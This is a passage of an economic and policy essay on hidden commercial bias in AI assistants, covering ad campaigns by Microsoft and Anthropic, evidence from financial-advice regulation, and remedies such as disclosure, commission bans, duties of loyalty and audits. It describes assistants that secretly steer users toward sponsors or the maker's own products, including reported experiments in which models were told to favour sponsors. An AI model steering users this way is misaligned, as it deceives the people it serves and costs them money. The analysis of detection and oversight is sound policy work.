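On an earnings call in November 2025, transcribed in Fintool's *StubHub* (2025), StubHub's finance chief estimated that the rule requiring full prices had caused a one-time drop of about 10 per cent in the size of the North American resale market. StubHub had an interest in blaming the rule for slower growth.

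In its 2015 experiment, StubHub took in about 17 per cent less from visitors who saw full prices than from those who didn't. The comparison needs some caution, but the market-wide fall in 2025 was smaller, even though fees seem to have been higher by then. A likely reason is that in 2015 a buyer put off by StubHub's full price could find a price that looked lower on another site, and by 2025 she couldn't. If so, StubHub had lost some sales to competitors because it alone showed full prices, and a rule for everyone removed that part of the loss.

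The company did not suffer much. StubHub's *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that total sales on the site grew by 6 per cent in 2025, to $9.2 billion, and that its share of the North American resale market rose to about half. A smaller market need not be bad for buyers either, since people would probably have regretted or been unable to afford some of the lost purchases.

Visible fees should also give sites a reason to undercut each other. StubHub reduced its share of each sale from about 20 to 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but it described this as a deliberate push for market share that had begun earlier, and it expects to return to around 20 per cent in 2026. The rule has changed the prices buyers see, but its effect on what they pay is less clear so far.

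At least the largest hotel companies have followed the rule too. Consumers' Checkbook's *New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets* describes spot checks in which the five largest in the US, including Hilton, all showed total prices. New York City has its own hotel fee rule. In *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, Mahoney forecasts that it will save consumers $46 million to $67 million in 2026 by reducing the time they spend searching, not counting any effect on prices.

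The federal rule covers only charges a customer has to pay. A hotel must now include a mandatory resort fee in its advertised price, but it can still advertise a cheap room and charge a high price for optional parking, as Hilton does in Gabaix and Laibson's example.

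## Whether a rival gains by exposing paid answers

A company that can prove a competitor's answers are biased still has to decide whether telling the public would be profitable. Microsoft and Anthropic have both run large campaigns warning people about a bigger competitor. In 2012 Microsoft attacked Google for ranking shopping results partly by payment, and in 2026 Anthropic attacked the arrival of ads in AI chatbots. In both cases the competitor had already announced the practice, so there was nothing to uncover.

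### What the accuser wins and loses

Suppose a small AI company has 10 million users, each worth $20 a year after running costs. It finds that a much larger competitor's assistant favours sponsors, and it spends $5 million on a campaign to tell people. Of the competitor's users, 50 million see the campaign, a fifth of those believe it, and a tenth of the believers leave. With these invented figures, the first year might go as follows:

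| | Assumption | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Users won | 1 million people leave the competitor and half of them choose the accuser | +$10 million |
| Distrust of all assistants | 1 per cent of the accuser's own users give up on AI assistants | −$2 million |
| Campaign | Testing, evidence and advertising | −$5 million |
| Retaliation and legal costs | The competitor advertises back and complains to a regulator | −$1 million |
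| Total | | +$2 million |

In general,

gain = m(sn − dU) − K − R

where n is the number of people who leave the competitor, s the share of them who join the accuser, and m the yearly margin on each user. U is the number of users the accuser already had, and d the share of them it loses to general distrust. K covers the campaign, retaliation and legal costs. R is the income the accuser gives up by promising never to take sponsors' money itself.

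The table sets R at zero, which fits a company that had no plans to take money from sponsors and so gives up no revenue by promising not to. If the company could have earned $1 per user from sponsors, the promise would cost it $10.4 million a year, and the campaign's $2 million gain would become an $8.4 million loss.

Small changes in the other assumptions would also wipe out the accuser's profit. If 60 per cent of the people who leave, rather than half, went to other companies' assistants, whose makers paid nothing for the campaign, the accuser would only break even. It would lose money if 15 per cent of the audience believed it rather than 20 per cent, and people have good reason to doubt a warning from a company that profits when they switch.

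The accuser would also lose more to general distrust if it were larger. With 20 million existing users instead of 10 million, it would lose $4 million and again only break even.

### How an accusation can hurt the accuser

Patti Williams, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton about a dispute between two soup makers. Progresso had done well with ads suggesting that Campbell's classic soups were childish, and Campbell's, the market leader, did not respond. Campbell's later launched a smaller line and advertised that it contained no MSG, a flavour enhancer, while Progresso's soups did. Progresso fought back, and eventually each company took claims about the other to the Better Business Bureau.

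In experiments, Williams and her colleague Raghuram Iyengar found that the more of these back-and-forth ads people saw, the worse their opinion of soup in general became. Williams believes this happened because the claims cast doubt on soup itself as well as on one brand. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect, and people may not have bought less soup as a result.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a warning does not put an honest firm at risk of losing customers. It makes guests wary of extras at every hotel, but they can see that the honest hotel includes them in its price. Soup buyers can similarly check the label for MSG. Users of an AI assistant cannot see whether its maker takes money from sponsors, so an honest maker could lose some of its own users after a warning about another assistant.

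In an Ipsos survey cited in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*, 63 per cent of US adults agreed that ads make them trust AI search results less, and 24 per cent disagreed. But people don't necessarily leave a service they distrust. In the shopping experiment Zac and Gal described, people trusted AI assistants less than search but still spent more with them.

According to Williams, the conventional wisdom is that smaller companies should run comparative ads and market leaders should ignore them. That fits the calculation above. A leader has more users to lose to general distrust, and answering an accusation also draws attention to it. If so, the company that can best afford to investigate a competitor's assistant may have the least reason to publish the results.

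### Microsoft's campaign against paid ranking

In 2012 Google replaced its product search with a service in which merchants paid for every listing. That November Microsoft began a campaign called "Scroogled" to promote its search engine, Bing. In *Don't Get Scroogled*, Bing's marketing chief, Nichols, accused Google of deciding which products to show, and how prominently, partly by how much merchants had paid. He called this "pay-to-rank" and argued that shoppers could easily mistake an ad for an honest search result. At least one of the largest online retailers had refused to pay, so its offers were missing.

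Microsoft did not need experiments to prove any of this because Google disclosed that payment was one of several factors in the ranking, though according to Nichols the disclosure was in a footer or behind a disclaimer. He promised that Bing would not let payments influence its search results or adopt pay-to-rank for shopping.

Microsoft's Scroogled campaign seems to have won Bing few of Google's users. MarTech's *Is Microsoft's Scroogled Campaign Working?* reports that Google handled 66.7 per cent of US searches in September 2012 and 66.9 per cent a year later. Bing reached a record 18 per cent, but its gains came from Yahoo.

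These figures rule out a mass departure from Google but not a small one. If one Google search in 20 was for shopping and a tenth of those moved to Bing, Google's share of all searches would have fallen by only a third of a percentage point. Google may also have been gaining users for other reasons.

Microsoft's own research was much more flattering to the campaign. Among people who visited the Scroogled website, Microsoft found that Google's favourability fell from 45 to 5 per cent. Visitors also became 7 per cent more likely to recommend Bing and 10 per cent less likely to recommend Google. But people who visit an anti-Google website may be unusually easy to persuade. Even those it persuaded could shop directly on a retailer's site and keep using Google for everything else, in which case Bing would have gained nothing.

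Microsoft's own reputation may also have been a problem. By early 2013 the campaign had turned to Gmail, which scanned people's messages to choose ads. Williams thought consumers might trust Google more than Microsoft with their privacy.

Microsoft also had similar income to protect. While launching the campaign, Nichols acknowledged that Bing accepted advertisements and enhanced listings. In 2013, within a year of promising not to rank its shopping results by payment, Microsoft closed Bing Shopping, so it no longer had a separate shopping search to which the promise could apply. People who searched for products on Bing saw paid listings in its ordinary results instead. In the MarTech article, Danny Sullivan found these listings very similar to Google's. Microsoft said that shops could still appear free of charge through another feature, but Sullivan thought Google could arguably say the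 same.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test labelled ads in ChatGPT. On 4 February Anthropic published its pledge to keep ads out of Claude and released four commercials. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described one in which a man doing pull-ups asks an AI assistant how to get visible abs quickly. The assistant starts with exercise advice, then tries to sell him insoles that would make him taller. The commercial ends with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

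Anthropic showed two of the commercials around the Super Bowl on 8 February and expected them to reach about 120 million viewers. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that the company spent millions of dollars on its first Super Bowl appearance. The commercials didn't name OpenAI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said they weren't meant to be about any other company. Leaving out the name may have reduced the legal risk, but it also made the warning apply to every assistant except Claude.

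OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads in that way. He had a point, since OpenAI had announced labelled ads below the answer, whereas the assistant in the commercial goes straight from advice to a sales pitch. Anthropic argued more carefully in its written pledge that advertising tends to spread once a company depends on it. The commercial dramatised that prediction in a way that viewers could easily take for a description of ChatGPT.

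Altman also criticized Anthropic's business, saying it sold "an expensive product to rich people", blocked companies it disliked from using its coding product, and wanted to dictate other companies' business models, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, thought Altman's response was a mistake because a market leader that writes a long rebuttal confirms that the smaller company is a serious threat, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad*.

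Fear of retaliation can still keep competitors from exposing each other if each has something similar to hide. In Normann and Wenzel's two-firm laboratory markets, a firm could punish its rival by revealing an add-on that both were hiding. OpenAI could not retaliate against Anthropic this way because Claude had no ads to expose.

Altman's reply may have helped users by making it more embarrassing for OpenAI to abandon one of its advertising principles. He wrote that the company's most important advertising principle ruled out what the commercials showed, and that "we know our users would reject that". OpenAI had already published the principle, but its chief executive had now repeated it in a widely reported argument.

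### Did Claude take users from ChatGPT?

Claude grew faster than its competitors in the days after the game. The table combines daily user estimates from the bank BNP Paribas, cited by EMARKETER, with app downloads from *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026). The market shares come from the data firm Sensor Tower, as reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026).

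| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in daily users after the game | +11% | +2.7% | +1.4% |
| Change in app downloads, game week against mid-January | +211% | −2% | −12% |
| Share of the AI assistant market, 31 May | 10.3% | 46.4% | 27.7% |

Claude had the larger percentage rise in daily users, but ChatGPT, the target of its rival's attack, almost certainly added more people. ChatGPT had more than 390 million daily users in December 2025, according to Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), so a rise of 2.7 per cent would be over 10 million people. Claude would have needed about 96 million daily users to gain as many from an 11 per cent rise, and its apps had only 9 million monthly users in August 2025.

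Downloads also suggest that ChatGPT did not lose most of the users Claude gained. Claude's daily downloads rose by roughly 133,000, from about 63,000 in mid-January. ChatGPT had 56 million downloads that month, so a fall of 2 per cent would mean about 36,000 fewer a day. Even if all of those people had chosen Claude instead, they would explain only about a quarter of its gain. Existing ChatGPT users who added Claude without deleting ChatGPT would not show up as a loss.

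The commercials may still have paid for themselves. Ariel estimates that Claude's app revenue, after app store fees, rose from $270,000 a day to a peak of $545,000. If that increase lasted, it would add about $8 million a month, before the cost of serving the new users.

But the growth may have had other causes. OpenAI, Google and Meta advertised at the same game, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the week before. Claude's downloads had already nearly doubled by early February, when Anthropic was promoting the commercials on social media. Many viewers had probably never heard of Claude, so a commercial that only introduced it might have attracted as many users. Without a comparable audience that saw such a commercial, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from the warning about ads.

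Political events make the following months even harder to interpret. In March OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a public dispute with it over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A group called QuitGPT organised a boycott of ChatGPT and says that 4 million people joined. Pearl notes that the group was protesting the military deal.

Monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million from May (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Visits rose by 6.5 per cent in the days after the game. If that increase had lasted, it would account for about 13 million of the 621 million monthly visits added by April. On this estimate, the other 608 million need another explanation, though the commercials may also have contributed to them by making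 later news about Claude more noticeable.

Advertising may have mattered even though few visits came from paid links, since someone who sees a television commercial and types in Claude's address counts as a direct visitor. Anthropic also spent much more on advertising than the Super Bowl campaign cost. Sostav.ru's *Anthropic не планирует зарабатывать на рекламе* (2026) reports that the company's advertising costs for the first half of 2026 were $273 million higher than a year earlier.

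ChatGPT's market share fell from over 50 per cent at the start of the year to 46.4 per cent by the end of May. However, visits to its website were already falling before OpenAI announced any ads. In December 2025, they fell by almost 6 per cent, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28 per cent (Fortune, 2026). By May, Gemini had well over twice Claude's share, although its owner, Google, runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. If ads were driving people away from ChatGPT, many of them seem to have been willing to switch to a company that depends on advertising.

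The size of ChatGPT's lead also depends on whether one counts users or sessions. ChatGPT still had more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). A person who opens Claude once a month and ChatGPT every day can count as a user of both, but almost all of her sessions are with ChatGPT.

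### Ads kept spreading

OpenAI expanded its advertising despite the campaign. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in February, and by October OpenAI put the number at over 1.2 billion a week. Ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days.

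Google also moved toward putting ads in its chatbot. When Anthropic made its pledge, Google still said the Gemini app would remain free of ads, but by December it was recruiting someone to build them. Microsoft had run the campaign for "honest search", but its Copilot assistant carried ads before ChatGPT did, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's campaign therefore seems to have helped Anthropic without doing much to restrain its competitors. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, an honest product can attract the customers who object to a practice and leave the rest with the firms that profit from it. OpenAI labels the ads it sells, so people who stay may consider them a fair exchange for a free assistant.

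### What a promise never to sell ads is worth

Ten months after making its pledge, Anthropic was still keeping it. The company's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public includes no advertising tier or sponsored answers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and metered use of its models.

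So far the pledge has probably cost Anthropic little. ChatGPT's ads earn about $2 billion a year from 1.2 billion weekly users, or about $1.67 per user. If Anthropic earned as much from each of the 157 million people who used Claude's apps in August, ads would bring in about $260 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised first-half revenue. Claude's users may be worth more to advertisers than the average ChatGPT user, but even several times that amount would be small relative to Anthropic's revenue.

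This makes the pledge easier to believe for now, because Anthropic has little to gain by breaking it. It also limits what other companies can learn from the pledge. In the calculation at the start of this section, Anthropic's R is close to zero, whereas OpenAI would give up a business already earning billions. EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott argued in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude is "just not competitive" as a consumer product, despite its strong position with businesses. If Claude became competitive with consumers, Anthropic would give up more revenue by keeping the pledge.

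Anthropic may also need more money. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, and Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that such commitments and the share sale could make it harder for the company to keep refusing ads. Its pledge does not rule out a later change. Altman called ads a "last resort" before OpenAI introduced them.

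Breaking the pledge openly would be embarrassing after such a prominent campaign, and might be legally risky. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that in November a US judge allowed key claims to proceed in a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of its expensive Max plan. The customers object to the promise of "5x or 20x more usage". The judge dismissed other claims, and the case isn't about ads in Claude, but it shows that a specific marketing promise can end up in court. Users therefore have some reason to trust such promises, though cautious companies also have a reason not to make them.

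Users can check only part of Anthropic's pledge. Someone would post a screenshot within hours if a sponsored link appeared next to a conversation, but a sponsor's influence on the answer itself would be as hard to detect as in any other assistant. A company that secretly took sponsors' money to influence answers could make the same promise and still show no ads indefinitely. The absence of ads is therefore little evidence that answers are free of hidden bias.

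Anthropic also plans to let Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. It says that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate these transactions, but it does not rule out taking a commission on them. A traveller could ask Claude to book her flight to Lisbon and see no ads, yet Anthropic could earn more if she bought the $610 ticket than if she bought another. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends this. A pledge that properly covered hidden bias would have to mention commissions and include some outside check on the answers.

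### When the practice is a secret

Neither campaign shows what would happen if a rival exposed hidden bias, because Google had disclosed that payments affected its rankings and OpenAI had announced its ads. Their competitors could quote those statements and did not have to persuade anyone that the practices existed.

Secret payments, once exposed, might damage a company more than disclosed ads do. ChatGPT users knew about the ads and could skip them or turn them off, so many had little reason to be angry. Someone who learned that an assistant had secretly been taking money to recommend flights might feel deceived and leave, even if she had lost very little. Few of the participants in Salvi and colleagues' study gave up their books when they learned of the steering, but they had only just started using the chatbot and had not trusted it with anything important.

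On the other hand, an accuser would have a much harder case to make. It would need good evidence of the bias and might face a denial that users couldn't judge. If it alleged a secret payment that it couldn't prove, it might also face a lawsuit. Even Kodak's claims about ink, which were far easier to check, led to a regulator's inquiry.

A company is best placed to expose a rival's paid answers if it earns nothing from paid answers itself and doesn't expect to. Anthropic was close to this position, but Microsoft was not. A small market share also helps, because the company has few users to lose if people come to distrust AI assistants in general. But it still needs enough money to reach the public, and a product distinctive enough that people who leave the biased assistant will choose it over other unbiased ones.

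Switching also has to be easy, but that is not enough. Google users could try Bing by typing a different address, yet Google's share barely changed. Assistants that remember past conversations may be harder to leave, because users would have to explain their circumstances again to a new one.

The remaining conditions, evidence of bias that is easy to gather and harm that users cannot avoid by themselves, tend to conflict. For example, comparing prices exposes biased flight recommendations but also protects users from them, whereas biased advice about insomnia is hard to avoid and hard to prove.

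Payday loans may come closest to meeting both conditions. Wu and colleagues could count how often models promoted payday lenders to someone in financial distress, and the result takes no expertise to understand. The borrower has few ways to protect herself. She also has little money for a subscription, so a rival that published such figures would have to recover its costs from better-off users who heard about them and began to wonder about their own answers.

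## What oversight can do that competition does not

Gabaix and Laibson warn that even where firms hide prices, the costs of regulation could easily outweigh its benefits. They also suggest ways to check whether firms are hiding anything, since customers may not know a price just because it is hard to look up. One check is to pay people for accurate guesses about what they will spend on printer ink. If printer makers are hiding the cost, far more guesses should be too low than too high. Another is to follow bank customers who have just paid a fee. A customer who paid it knowingly will probably pay it again, but one who did not expect it should become less likely to pay it than someone who has never encountered it.

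It is difficult to check whether users of AI assistants correctly estimate how much steering costs them, or whether they learn from experience. Only the maker could say whether a user's estimate is right, and a traveller steered into overpaying for a flight sees no separate fee that she could learn from.

Gabaix and Laibson consider four remedies for hidden prices and have doubts about all of them. A regulator could make printer companies display the ink cost of a page, but disclosure rules for credit cards and mortgages have had mixed success, and a bank account has too many possible charges to sum up in one figure. The regulator could also require warnings like those on cigarettes. It could force printer makers to accept other companies' cartridges, but that risks discouraging innovation. Finally, it could cap the markup, as Singapore does for hotel phone calls, though Gabaix and Laibson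 think such caps often do more harm than good.

Competition has trouble correcting bias in AI assistants because users don't suspect it, rivals can't prove it, and makers earn money from it. Regulators can require disclosure to inform users and independent audits to provide evidence of bias. To weaken the financial incentive, they can limit commissions or impose a legal duty of loyalty to the user. Governments have already applied disclosure rules, commission bans and stricter duties to human financial advisers, and researchers have measured some of the results.

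### A disclosure rule that covered one product

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) trained people to visit life insurance agents in India as customers and ask for a recommendation. The right recommendation was usually term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Combined with a savings account, it could be worth more than six times as much as a whole life policy, which mixes insurance with saving. But whole life policies paid agents several times the commission.

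In pilot visits, the customers said they wanted protection against risk and preferred to save with a bank. Only 9 per cent of the agents recommended term insurance. One agent asked a customer who wanted term insurance whether he was planning to kill himself. In a later experiment, customers who said they didn't understand insurance were more likely to get the wrong recommendation than those who claimed to know something about it.

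From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which combine life insurance with investment in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the rule added only how much of that money went to them. Before the rule, agents recommended unit-linked policies in 80 to 90 per cent of visits. Immediately afterwards, they did so in 40 to 65 per cent.

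Customers did not get better advice, however. Agents instead recommended whole life policies, on which they could still keep their commissions secret, and were no more likely than before to suggest term insurance. After adjusting for differences between the agents visited before and after the rule, Anagol and colleagues estimated that unit-linked recommendations fell by 19 percentage points and whole life recommendations rose by 17. The rule took effect for all agents at once, so there was no comparison group, but a gradual change in fashion is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

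The rule covered only one product because of a quarrel between regulators. India's stock market regulator had complained that unit-linked policies escaped the rules for other investments in shares, and the insurance regulator responded by tightening the rules for those policies alone. A disclosure rule for AI assistants could leave a similar gap. If it covered payments from sponsors but not a maker's preference for its own products, makers might then favour their own products more.

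Disclosure also had no visible effect through customers' own actions. Agents gave customers who asked about commissions the same recommendations as everyone else. This fits the weak effect of "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Disclosure may work mainly by embarrassing sellers, who can then look for another product to sell.

Anagol and colleagues also tested competition by having some customers say they had heard about a policy from another agent they might buy from, and others from a friend. Overall, mentioning another agent did not make agents more likely to recommend term insurance. It did so only for customers who needed term insurance but had been told that whole life was good. Even then, agents usually recommended term insurance in addition to whole life, so they corrected the other agent's mistake without giving up their own commission.

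### When the UK banned commissions

The UK went further and, at the end of 2012, banned investment advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose products they recommended. In April 2014 it extended the ban, part of reforms called the Retail Distribution Review, to online platforms that sell investment funds.

Some of these platforms publish "best buy" lists, which are probably the closest parallel in human advice to an AI assistant's recommendations. The lists are free, the platforms say they are based on careful research, and customers use them without meeting an adviser. They can be very influential. About 300,000 clients of Hargreaves Lansdown, the largest platform, followed its recommendation and put $2 billion into the main fund of Woodford Investment Management, which later collapsed.

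*Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) studied three leading investment platforms from 2006 to 2015. A platform was about three times as likely to add one of its own funds to its best-buy list as an otherwise identical fund from another company. If a fund paid the platform an extra annual commission of 0.42 per cent of the money invested, its long-run chance of being on the list rose from 4.2 to 6.4 per cent.

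Investors responded less to a recommendation when the platform ran the fund itself, a conflict of interest they could usually see. The same investors made no such allowance for commissions, which the platforms did not disclose.

The lists were still useful, since recommended funds beat others in the same category by 0.60 percentage points a year. But about 60 per cent of the recommendations were for funds that the research company Morningstar also rated highly. The platforms' other choices, which included more of their own funds and more high-commission funds, did no better than average. A user can be better off with biased advice than with none, which gives her little reason to suspect the advice.

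After the ban, the annual cost to investors fell by 0.26 percentage points on funds that were available throughout, and by 0.33 points when Cookson and colleagues included the cheaper funds that platforms added. On an investment of £10,000, that is £26 to £33 a year. The recommendations also became more informative. These results come from comparing the years before and after the ban, so other changes in the fund market may explain part of the improvement. As in India, bias also shifted towards what the rule did not cover, with platforms favouring their own funds more strongly than before.

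The results for human advisers were less clear. The *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) was the first official assessment of the reforms, by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. It found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, and that product prices dropped by at least the amount of the old commissions. But advisers now had to charge customers directly, and some customers paid more for advice. Fedorova, in *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*, reports an estimate by the accountants Grant Thornton that the total annual cost of advice and investments fell only from 2.86 to 2.56 per cent.

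### Reducing commissions or ending them

A regulator could reduce commissions on AI recommendations instead of banning them, but a partial cut might make naive users worse off. In the adapted model from earlier, 90 per cent of users were naive, and steering earned the maker $8 a month from each of them and cost each of them $12. The table below assumes that halving the commission changes neither the assistant's recommendations nor the sponsors' prices, and that abolishing it ends the steering.

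| | No limit | Commission halved | Commission abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $2.80 | $6.40 | $10 |
| Total for an informed user | $4.80 | $8.40 | $10 |
| Total for a naive user | $14.80 | $18.40 | $10 |

Halving the commission lets sponsors keep money that used to hold down the subscription price, while naive users still lose $12 to steering. A maker that earned less from steering might well steer less, especially if it feared for its reputation. But it might also accept the lower payment and steer as much as before.

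Abolishing the commission saves a naive user $4.80 a month and costs an informed user $5.20, because other people's mistakes no longer subsidize her subscription. The average cost falls from $13.80 to $10. But the subscription price rises from $2.80 to $10, so some people will no longer buy an assistant.

### Did people lose access to advice?

Opponents of the UK ban made the same objection. They argued that advisers who had lived on commissions would have to bill their clients, and that people with small savings might go without advice. The FCA's 2014 review found little evidence that advice had become much less available. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), which the FCA carried out jointly with the Treasury, found more cause for concern. The number of advisers had fallen, and 69 per cent of those surveyed for their trade body said they had turned potential clients away in the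 past year, most commonly because serving them would not have been worth the cost.

According to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous 12 months, up from 3.1 million in 2017. But advice remained mainly a service for the wealthy, and the average client had over £150,000 under advice. Of people with at least £10,000 to invest, 54 per cent had received no formal help with their decisions in the past year. The most common reason people gave for not seeking full advice was that they didn't think they needed it.

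These figures do not show how many people would have had advice without the ban, or whether that advice would have been worth having. The problem persists despite several attempts to fix it. The FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* estimates that advice and guidance still fail to serve about 23 million people properly. Since April 2026, firms have been able to offer them "targeted support", a simpler kind of help than full advice.

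Evidence from elsewhere conflicts. BVI (2023), the German fund industry's association, argues that households put less money into funds after countries banned commissions, though its members had an interest in that conclusion. Israel reduced commissions in 2013 instead of banning them, and the cuts varied by type of fund, which allows a better comparison. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* reports that the reform led to much lower fund charges and that more money then flowed into the funds. Lower charges seem to have attracted investors, regardless of how the reform affected their advisers.

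Advising someone with £5,000 takes a human adviser nearly as long as advising someone with £150,000, but an AI assistant can answer another question at very little cost. A ban on hidden payments would also still let the assistant's maker replace hidden commissions with labelled advertising. In the adapted model, the subscription could stay at $2.80 if labelled ads brought in $7.20 per user. The users most at risk of losing access would be those on services that labelled ads could not pay for.

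### A duty to serve the user

A commission ban leaves a maker free to favour its own products, as the UK platforms did. A duty of loyalty is broader because it requires an adviser to put the client's interests first, whatever the source of the conflict.

In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule of this kind for brokers who advised people on retirement accounts. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied sales of variable annuities, a retirement investment that pays brokers high commissions, after the proposal. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, total sales fell 19 per cent, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, while sales of the most expensive kinds fell 52 per cent.

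The department did not finalise the rule until April 2016, so sellers must have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Some of the fall may have had other causes, and the sales totals don't show whether people who no longer bought an annuity found something better. But sales of expensive products fell far more than sales across the whole market, as one would expect if brokers had been selling them partly for the commission.

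In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), Lindsay Owens and Nia Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, a US advocacy group, propose a similar duty for AI agents that shop, book and invest for people. They start from the law that governs human agents. A real estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. Under their proposal, an assistant asked to book a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's needs, even if another airline offered the assistant's maker a bigger kickback.

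Their evidence that the problem already exists is weaker than their proposal. They rely on Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which the researchers told the models to favour sponsors. They also cite Walmart's chief executive, who said in April 2026 that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35 per cent more than those who didn't. But people planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help. Few shoppers would also expect Walmart's assistant to send them to another store.

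Owens and Law expect companies to object that they don't understand their models well enough to guarantee loyalty. They reply that companies shouldn't deploy such models. Taken literally, this would rule out every current assistant, including one whose maker took no money from sponsors, since any model may have learned to favour famous brands from its training data. A workable duty would have to cover what the company controls, such as its contracts, the instructions it writes and the behaviour it rewards in training.

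The duty would also be easier to enforce as a ban on conflicts of interest than as a requirement to give the best advice. A court can establish whether a model's maker took a commission on sleeping pills, but it would struggle to decide whether a particular answer about insomnia was the best one available. Owens and Law describe the duty as a starting point that is probably not enough by itself, and they also want stronger antitrust enforcement and privacy protection.

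### What existing law covers

Some hidden bias is probably illegal already. US law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long applied this ban to paid search rankings. In letters to search companies in 2002 and 2013, it told them to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. In 2013 it added that a service answering by voice should disclose paid results aloud. An assistant that secretly recommended a sponsor's flight would clearly conflict with this guidance, though the guidance is not a binding rule. The FTC could even more easily bring a case against a company that had publicly promised to keep advertisers out of its assistant's answers, because it could cite the promise.

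EU law is more specific. Since 2022, its consumer rules have banned search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking. The ban covers results for a consumer's "online search query", a term that fits a request for flights to Lisbon better than a long conversation about insomnia. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and overpaying by $130 for a flight may not qualify. For investments, the EU has barred independent advisers from taking commissions from fund managers since January 2018. As Cookson and colleagues point out, these advisers include platforms that make recommendations.

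A maker that favours its own products may escape rules about payment, because nobody has paid it. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts such favouritism, but it applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers".

Owens and Law agree that existing rules on unfair practices and paid endorsements give US authorities useful tools. But the rules provide no way to find out about a payment that both sides want to keep secret. Authorities can't rely on complaints either, because an airline passenger, for example, won't complain about a commission she has never heard of.

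### Getting the evidence

Better evidence can reduce the penalty needed to deter illegal steering. Suppose steering earns a maker $8 a month from each naive user, and the authorities discover one case in 20. The penalty would have to exceed $160 per user for each month of steering to make it unprofitable on average. If audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty just above $16 would be enough.

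A regulator can obtain data that a competitor can't. For their study, Cookson and colleagues got data from the FCA on the commissions each fund paid and the funds each platform recommended. They could also compare the platforms' recommendations with the ratings of Morningstar's analysts, who judged the same funds but received no share of the commissions. The analysts showed no preference for platforms' own funds or for funds that paid higher commissions, so it's unlikely that the platforms favored those funds for some quality the data didn't capture.

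An auditor of AI assistants would need similar access. If the bias comes from written instructions, the auditor can ask the same questions with and without them, which supplies the missing term in Qiu and Mei's formula. If it comes from training, there may be no unbiased version of the model to compare. The auditor would then have to examine which answers the company rewarded, test versions of the model saved before the training that may have introduced the bias, and read the company's contracts with sponsors.

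Qiu and Mei argue that a trustworthy system must let auditors locate a commercial intervention and estimate how the answer would have differed without it, and must let users discount or reverse its effects. These requirements are harder to meet when the influence is less visible. Software can already detect, with high accuracy, ads that a model has inserted into its text, but a sponsor may pay for a more favourable description of a whole type of product, a nudge towards a particular action, or a gradual change in what the user wants. An audit that only counted brand names would miss all of these.

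An auditor could miss bias that enters before the model starts writing. If an assistant searched only airlines that paid its maker, it could compare their flights accurately and still favor those airlines. The auditor would have to check which options the assistant considered as well as which one it chose.

Even regulators sometimes get incomplete data. The FCA collected data from the four largest fund platforms, but Cookson and colleagues had to leave one out because important figures were missing. The FCA also required them to keep the platforms anonymous and not to publish results for individual companies. Investors could learn from the study that hidden commissions had influenced best-buy lists, but not which platforms' lists, and an honest platform could not use the findings to advertise against a biased one.

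### The case for leaving it to the market

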